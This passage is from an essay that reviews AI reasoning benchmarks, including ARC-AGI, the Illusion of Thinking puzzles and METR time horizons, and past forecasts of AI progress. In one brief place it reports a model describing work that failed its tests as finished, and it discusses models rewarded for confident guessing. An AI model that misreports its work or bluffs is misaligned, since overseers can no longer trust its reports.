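The effect of irrelevant details deserves more weight than the effect of new numbers. Changing only the numbers made little difference to the strongest models, and some of the variation between versions is chance. A model that is right 95% of the time will usually score between about 91% and 99% on a set of 100 questions. The effect of irrelevant details is too large to be explained by chance. It may partly reflect a habit of using every number given, which works on real exams because setters seldom include a number that doesn't matter.

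Having models reason before answering reduced the problem but did not remove it. The stronger claim, that models only imitate familiar steps, is hard to maintain now that they have found new proofs. Those proofs do not settle whether models still fall for irrelevant details, since a model can be very good at mathematics and still misjudge what a customer is asking for in an email.

### The Illusion of Thinking

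*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), another Apple paper, started the most heated of these arguments. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

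Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but accuracy fell to nearly zero from around eight disks. The accuracy of all five reasoning models collapsed in the same way at some level of difficulty. As they approached that level, they wrote less working, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

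*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the test required a very long list of moves. When asked instead for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, the same generation of models nearly always wrote a correct one. The paper also noted that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, so some of the recorded failures were on impossible puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirmed this and found that models could solve River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks.

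A small chance of error on each move explains that failure better than limits on length do. If a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time, whatever the number of disks, it will finish 86% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of eight-disk puzzles and fewer than 1% of ten-disk puzzles. The models could write 64,000 tokens, and at roughly ten tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,600 and ten disks about 10,000.

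Some of the original results don't fit that explanation either. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve. In River Crossing, it failed by about the fourth move with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web contains fewer worked examples of River Crossing. If so, the models relied on familiarity more than their defenders admitted.

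Later work found ways to avoid the collapse. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They used a separate call to a small model for each move and chose the move by a vote among several answers. *LEAD* (2026), which tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle, also concludes that models need to break long tasks into parts to carry them out reliably.

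The weakness persisted in 2026 without such help. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) built a puzzle that a model is very unlikely to have seen. A hidden circuit combines several terms, each of which is 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The model knows the first few terms and has to find the next from examples. Suppose that in one example the known terms are 1, 0 and 1, and the output is 1. The two known 1s cancel out, so the next term must be 1. Each extra known term gives the model another value to track, but the reasoning stays the same.

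Leading models became much worse at finding the next term as the number of known terms grew, but this decline disappeared when they could write and run code. Apple's researchers had therefore found a real weakness, which persisted in later models. Most people who need a thousand exact steps can have the model write a program, so the weakness matters less in practice than the word "fundamental" suggested. It is more serious when a long chain of steps depends on judgement that nobody can write into a program.

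### ARC-AGI, versions 1 to 3

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system learns something new. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version consists of small games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player has to discover. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with the median person who completed the same level for the first time.

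| Version | Earlier language-model score | Best score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.5% (best model, March 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

The November scores come from *Results*, a page by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests. A model first passed 85% on version 1 after about five years, in an expensive OpenAI test in December 2024. Version 2 lasted at most 15 months, and version 3 less than six.

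Chollet had argued that making language models larger would not be enough, and GPT-4o's 5% supports this. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that he sees the later successes as a shift to systems that adapt while they work on a problem. His prediction was right about larger models, but as a forecast for the whole field it would have been wrong within months, because developers changed the method.

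Familiarity with the puzzle format also helped. ARC Prize (2025) found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt contained only numbers. The private puzzles were new to the model, but it was evidently very familiar with the format. Practice on one format can help even tiny models a great deal. A model with 76 million connections, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on version 2, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, but it would be of no use for anything else.

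Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around the model. In the official set-up of early 2026, a model lost its reasoning after every action and kept only the notes it had chosen to save. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it could keep its reasoning and summarise old material. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard set-up to keep comparisons fair. It now publishes results from both the standard set-up and others. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% in a non-standard set-up but 70.3% in the standard one, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

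Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude models that had scored close to zero reached 99% this way without further training. The 99% is inflated, because the games were public and the team reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better score. Still, models that appeared unable to work out the games must already have had most of the ability to do so. In Gamble's interview *AI for the Real World*, LeCun says that reliable agents must predict the consequences of their actions, and that language models are "just never going to get there" on everyday common sense and planning. The programs in this study do predict consequences, though only in a simple world of coloured squares.

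No single change explains the rise in scores. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with an openly available model, achieved by combining note-taking, code, further training and faster software.

Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize predicted that AI would still need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation doesn't regard this as proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite endings. It plans to release a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

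### Failures that have lasted longer

Some weaknesses of GPT-3, the best known being confident false statements, persist in much stronger models. In the simulated software company, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 described work that failed its tests as finished.

Adam Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, gave a reason for this persistence in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give one mark for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 marks on average, and honesty is worth zero. If each wrong answer instead cost three marks, a guess with probability p of being right would be worth

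p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only if p is above 75%. Training on the first scheme rewards bluffing, and training on the second would discourage it. If this is the main cause, the failure has lasted because of how developers train and test their models, and they could reduce it. It would be harder to fix for statements that nobody can mark.

Language models also still learn poorly from experience, though the weakness is narrower than before. Agents on ARC-AGI-3 learn an unfamiliar game within hours by keeping notes and reusing their own programs. Their weights don't change, so everything they have learned is in those notes and programs. That may be enough for a game with a few rules, but nobody has shown that it works for a job in which people pick up thousands of small facts and habits over months.

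Judgement without feedback has improved least clearly, as METR's borderline ratings for AI-designed evaluations suggest.

### "Past limits fell, so this one will"

People often use this record to argue that the remaining weaknesses will disappear too. To support that argument, they would have to count predictions, and only some of the claims above predicted that a weakness would be permanent.

| Claim | Called permanent? | Outcome by late 2026 |
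|---|---|---|
| More data won't make models trustworthy (Marcus and Davis, 2020) | Yes, without a test | Examples fixed, general claim still disputed |
| No network has learned long arithmetic (Lacker, 2020) | No | Out of date |
| Text can't teach a model about the moving table (LeCun, 2022) | Yes | Wrong by 2023 |
| Models imitate reasoning steps (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) | No, "current" models only | Hard to maintain |
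| Collapse on long puzzles may be fundamental (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) | Only possibly | Avoidable with tools, still there without them |
| AI will need more actions than people (ARC Prize, 2026) | Yes, as a hypothesis | Wrong within six months |
| Models will never have everyday common sense or plan well (LeCun) | Yes, without a test | Still disputed |

Two of these claims predicted a lasting failure and came with a clear test, and both were wrong. That is a bad record for confident predictions that a failure will last, but two cases are far too few to give a success rate. They are also unusual, because only a claim with a clear test can be proved wrong. Developers also need clear tests to train models, so the claims that could be proved wrong were about the kind of ability that improves fastest. They are therefore weak evidence about judgement or learning over months.

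The way critics chose their examples also affects the record. Marcus and Davis openly said that theirs were not a representative sample. They designed them to be difficult, tried them on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered sensibly. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time, at random. If a critic publishes only the failures and someone tries them again a year later, about 70% will appear to be fixed even if the model hasn't changed. Publishing only failures therefore makes a model look worse than it is and later progress look faster than it was.

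Critics can keep claiming a general weakness, such as "lacks common sense", after developers fix individual examples, because they need only one new example to support the claim, and among more than a billion users somebody will always find one. A fairer method is to define the kind of question in advance, draw new examples at random and see whether the failure rate falls from one model to the next. If the rate falls steadily on new examples, the weakness is probably temporary, particularly if developers also have a quick way to check answers. The weakness is more likely to last if models improve only on the published examples, or if the rate stays flat while they get better at everything else.

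### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show that early progress can be real and the final stage still slow. In March 2004, 15 driverless vehicles entered a 142-mile desert race held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and none got further than about seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. Google's project, by then called Waymo, first offered driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. It opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024.

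The sceptics who said in 2004 that cars would never drive themselves were wrong, as were the people who thought after the success of 2005 that full self-driving would soon follow. Ordinary driving was easy compared with handling a very large number of rare situations, any of which could kill someone.

Even confirming that a car handles those situations well enough takes a long time. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). If r is the rate for human drivers, a company needs about 3/r miles without a death to be 95% confident that its car is at least as safe as they are. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that this is 275 million miles at the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years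 to cover that distance.

The comparison fits language models best where a single failure can do serious harm, as with medical advice to the public or unsupervised changes to a payment system. However, software can spread without new vehicles or a separate launch in each city. Benchmark scores soon become too imprecise to measure the low failure rates that high-stakes work requires. By the same formula, an agent that completes 300 tasks in a row without a serious mistake could still make one in every 100 tasks on average.

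## Extending the trend lines, and how past forecasts fared

Since 2021, forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress by large margins. Anyone can check these errors because forecasters have to name a test and a date, which critics who call a failure permanent seldom do.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, offered prizes to professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of contest problems that his group had compiled into a test without multiple-choice options. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of MATH, and at least one person had told the group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

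*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first forecasts with the results. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. They had given both results almost no chance. Progress was somewhat faster than they predicted on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool a model.

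The jump on MATH came from a single Google model, Minerva, published on the date the forecasts were for. If Google had published it a day later, the best score on that date would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high.

The forecasters were not unusually careless. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50%.

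A year later the results were more mixed. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that his own forecast was slightly too high for MATH, where the score reached 69.6%, and slightly too low for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly again on MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining two existing models would already give about 74%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%.

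### AI 2027 and SWE-bench Verified

Forecasters who had come to expect fast progress sometimes overestimated it. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Respondents to a separate survey expected 88% by the end of 2025, but the result was 81%.

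Faults in the test partly explain these misses. OpenAI's later audit found enough faulty tasks to put the highest legitimate score at about 84%, so a model could hardly have reached either forecast score fairly. MATH was hard to forecast for the opposite reason, because scores started near zero and one new method could raise them by 40 points.

Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that, across all their numerical predictions, progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, with more data, they raised their estimate to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at roughly $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the pair's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

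The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) says in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had also thought faster progress was plausible, with the 50% horizon reaching eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Others underestimated progress, including a commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* who predicted that horizons would fall behind even the slower, seven-month trend before they reached 8 to 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, well above that trend.

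### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours by December, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by then, but Cotra thought growth might have sped up.

Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, half of that median. By 5 March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative and guessed that models would exceed 100 hours on the same kind of software tasks by the end of the year.

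That revision may prove too high. The horizon reported for the newest models in November was a working week, or about 40 hours, which is at the top of Cotra's January range and far below 100. But METR's November tasks include more open-ended work than its old ones, so the figure doesn't confirm or rule out either forecast.

Cotra had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. Cotra at first decided that this forecast had clearly failed too, but then found the case more ambiguous, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, a later post on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence.

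| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 57.1% | about 68% | Too low |
| Altered images, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 70.4% | somewhat less | Too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue, 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | about $20 billion | Slightly too low |
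| 50% horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra, January) | 24 hours | about 12 hours by February, 40 by November on new tasks | Probably too low |

### From 12 hours to a month of work

Extending METR's trend takes one line of arithmetic:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting horizon)

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. The table shows how many months after February 2026 the trend would reach that length, starting from 12 hours and from each end of METR's uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6.

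| Doubling time | From 12 hours | From 5.3 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 14 | 18 | 5 |
| 4.3 months | 16 | 21 | 6 |
| 7 months | 27 | 35 | 9 |

If the horizon starts at 12 hours, it would reach a month in April 2027, June 2027 or May 2028. The last column already looks wrong, because it puts a month-long horizon between July and November 2026, when the newest models had horizons of about a week, though on different tasks.

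Even within the 12-hour column, the choice of doubling time moves the date by more than a year. Fitting the line to all models since 2019 gives a doubling time of seven months, and fitting it only to recent models gives about four.

The doubling time could also keep shrinking even if models don't improve any faster. Cotra suspects that long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks. If so, an agent that has mastered the shorter tasks won't need to improve much to complete the projects, and its measured horizon could rise sharply. Cotra thought in March that this might be about to begin.

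### When tests run ahead of real work

All these dates refer to METR's tasks. If horizons on real work are shorter by a constant factor k, they reach a month later by

delay = doubling time × log₂(k)

With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a fivefold gap adds 10 months. The 33-fold gap that Naam calculated for OpenAI would add nearly 22. Those figures are for 80% success, so they are only a rough guide for a 50% horizon.

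A constant gap delays every milestone by the same amount, but a growing gap delays each milestone by more than the one before. If the gap doubled every year, for example, the horizon on real work would double every 6.7 months instead of every 4.3. The next table shows how many months after February 2026 the horizon on real work would reach one month.

| Gap in February 2026 | Gap stays the same | Gap doubles every year |
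|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 25 |
| 5-fold | 26 | 41 |
| 33-fold | 38 | 59 |

OpenAI's internal data suggest that the gap has grown at an 80% success rate, perhaps because some requests are impossible, but has hardly grown at 50%.

### An exponential or an S-curve

Nothing doubles forever, and many processes that start out exponential later level off in an S-curve. The trouble is that the two look alike at first. If E is the horizon that pure exponential growth would give and L is a ceiling, the simplest S-curve gives

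horizon = E ÷ (1 + E/L)

If the S-curve has a ceiling of 100 hours, it would have given a time horizon of 10.7 hours in February 2026, when the exponential trend, E, gave 12. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which was too wide to distinguish the two curves. When E reaches 167 hours, or one working month, the S-curve would be at 63 hours, and it would never reach a month.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more careful attempt to choose a curve. The researchers fitted eight shapes to four measures of AI progress, using only the earlier data each time, and checked how well each shape predicted the next six months. Three of the measures, including METR's horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. The best description was one straight line for older models and another, two to three times as steep,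 for reasoning models. (For horizons, a straight line means a constant doubling time.)

Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and they imply very different futures. One of the eight curves was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a specific date. None was an S-curve, though one could bend downwards. The study is therefore good evidence that progress had sped up by April 2026, but it can't show how long the faster pace will last.

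A new method can also begin before the old one runs out. The commenter who expected horizons to level off had a reasonable argument about S-curves, but arguing that growth must stop somewhere doesn't establish when it will stop, and horizons kept rising past the point where the commenter expected them to flatten.

### Scores without a natural unit

Gregory Lewis argues that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, and he gives an example of what goes wrong when people treat hours as one. After METR's correction, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719. If ability rose in proportion to minutes, the step between them would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

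Lewis also suspects that part of the acceleration since 2024 comes from the tests. METR's set combines very short tasks with longer ones, and a long task is partly a chain of short steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step task 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish it 67% of the time. The same improvement barely changes results on the short tasks, so steady progress would appear to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

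Something similar may have affected the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and that many of them test the reasoning that newer models excel at. If it did, the index and METR's chart share a distortion and don't confirm each other. The coding benchmark WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, fits this explanation because it uses a single kind of test throughout. Epoch AI offers a different explanation, which is that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for those conditions. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

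This objection doesn't change the date on which a measured horizon reaches 167 hours, only what people may conclude from it.

### A speed-up that may happen only once

Anyone extending a trend line also assumes that whatever drives it will keep growing. Reinforcement learning used to take a small share of the computing power for training, so developers could expand it much faster than their total computing power. Suppose it started at 1% of the computing power used for pre-training, and that this ratio grew tenfold a year. After two years the two would be equal, and from then on reinforcement learning could grow little faster than the total. On this view, the recent doubling times reflect a catch-up period that will end.

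The forum user nostalgebraist applies a version of this argument to METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. If AI assistance had separately sped up progress, one might expect the industry's pace to have doubled twice, but each company's pace doubled only once. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later.

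That is a strong objection to reading the public index as proof that AI is speeding up research. METR also saw internal evidence that Anthropic removed from the published assessment, so outsiders can't tell how far that evidence answers the objection.

The end of a catch-up period would delay distant milestones more than near ones. If the doubling time returned from 4.3 to seven months at the end of 2026, AI would reach a month-long horizon around October 2027 instead of June, and a year-long horizon (2,000 hours) in late 2029 instead of autumn 2028.

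### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Evidence that pre-training has sped up as well would weaken the case for a one-off gain from reinforcement learning. OpenAI published such evidence on 22 November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods harness an ability that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He therefore proposes to track how well base models predict text, before any reinforcement learning:

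loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the text that came next)

Lower is better. Another name for the loss is log-perplexity.

OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

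If a model typically gives the correct next piece of code a probability of 50%, a year at the old rate would raise that to 51%, and a year at the new rate would raise it to 58%. These figures assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

The break is large, but there are several reasons for caution. Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions that the sample of code is small, that OpenAI changed how its models split text during the period, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts. He also notes that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models improved enormously in those years despite the flat loss, so a steep fall in loss need not mean an equally steep gain in ability.

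A forum user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the break came from OpenAI delivering a backlog of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and in about March 2026 it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together.

As a rough check, the fitted lines give a total fall of 0.16 over two years at the old rate and nine months at the new one, or about 0.06 a year. That is well under half the new rate, so a backlog could account for much of the apparent acceleration. If it does, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up, and a few more models should show whether that happens.

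Broader measures have not shown the same break. METR published a tentative explanation on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). It suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output, so a better base model doesn't immediately raise scores that depend on long reasoning. If METR is right, OpenAI could still make gains through better post-training.

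On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It also falls over time. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but notes that it leaves out everything the model learns from reinforcement learning.

### 2027, or the 2030s

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had brought his median forecast for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecasts depended heavily on METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit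 that this method has two large weaknesses: nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be, and people disagree about how much the doubling time should shrink.

The November forecast is much more aggressive. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such a system would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

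Their main evidence is METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, which they convert to an AI speed-up of 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. But METR's interval for the total acceleration is wide. If the true figure is 1.3 times, the same 80% share gives an AI speed-up of only about 1.2 times.

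Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research judgement | by the end of 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less convincing than it seems. Staff reports are weak evidence in any case, because developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed.

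A slower forecast starts from what agents finish when researchers give them real work, which Naam thinks should replace extrapolated benchmarks as evidence. OpenAI's published success rates imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October 2026. If that horizon keeps doubling every five months, as it has recently, it would reach a month in mid-2029. The 80% horizon would reach a month in mid-2030 if a fifth of all requests are impossible, and in the 2040s if none are. These dates are rough because they are based on two points in time and rounded percentages. A system that could replace the best researchers would presumably need at least a month-long horizon on such work, and METR's results on judgement suggest it would need more than that.

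The slower calculation assumes a constant doubling time. Lifland and colleagues expect progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research, although their straight-line method gives 2027 without any acceleration, by assuming that the recent pace continues. Much therefore depends on whether AI's contribution to AI research keeps speeding up progress or is limited by a shortage of something else.

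A modest difference in how much each AI advance adds to the available research effort can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. As a simplified example, suppose that each step forward takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the last, because the easy ideas go first. If each step also doubles the effort available, a step that takes 12 months is followed by one of 9 months, then one of less than 7, and progress keeps accelerating. If each step raises the available effort by only 20%, the next steps take 15 months and then nearly 19.

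In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) says better models have added much more research labour than he expected, which makes him think full automation of AI research is closer. More labour may not be enough on its own, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. He argues that a doubling of pace without a computing bottleneck rules out the strongest versions of this worry, but a bottleneck could still appear later. Some improvements may also work only in larger models, so AI researchers couldn't discover them without more chips.

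Davidson therefore thinks an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after AI takes over the research, is more likely than before but far from inevitable. Someone could accept his argument that the research will be automated early and still expect slower progress afterwards than the November forecast implies.
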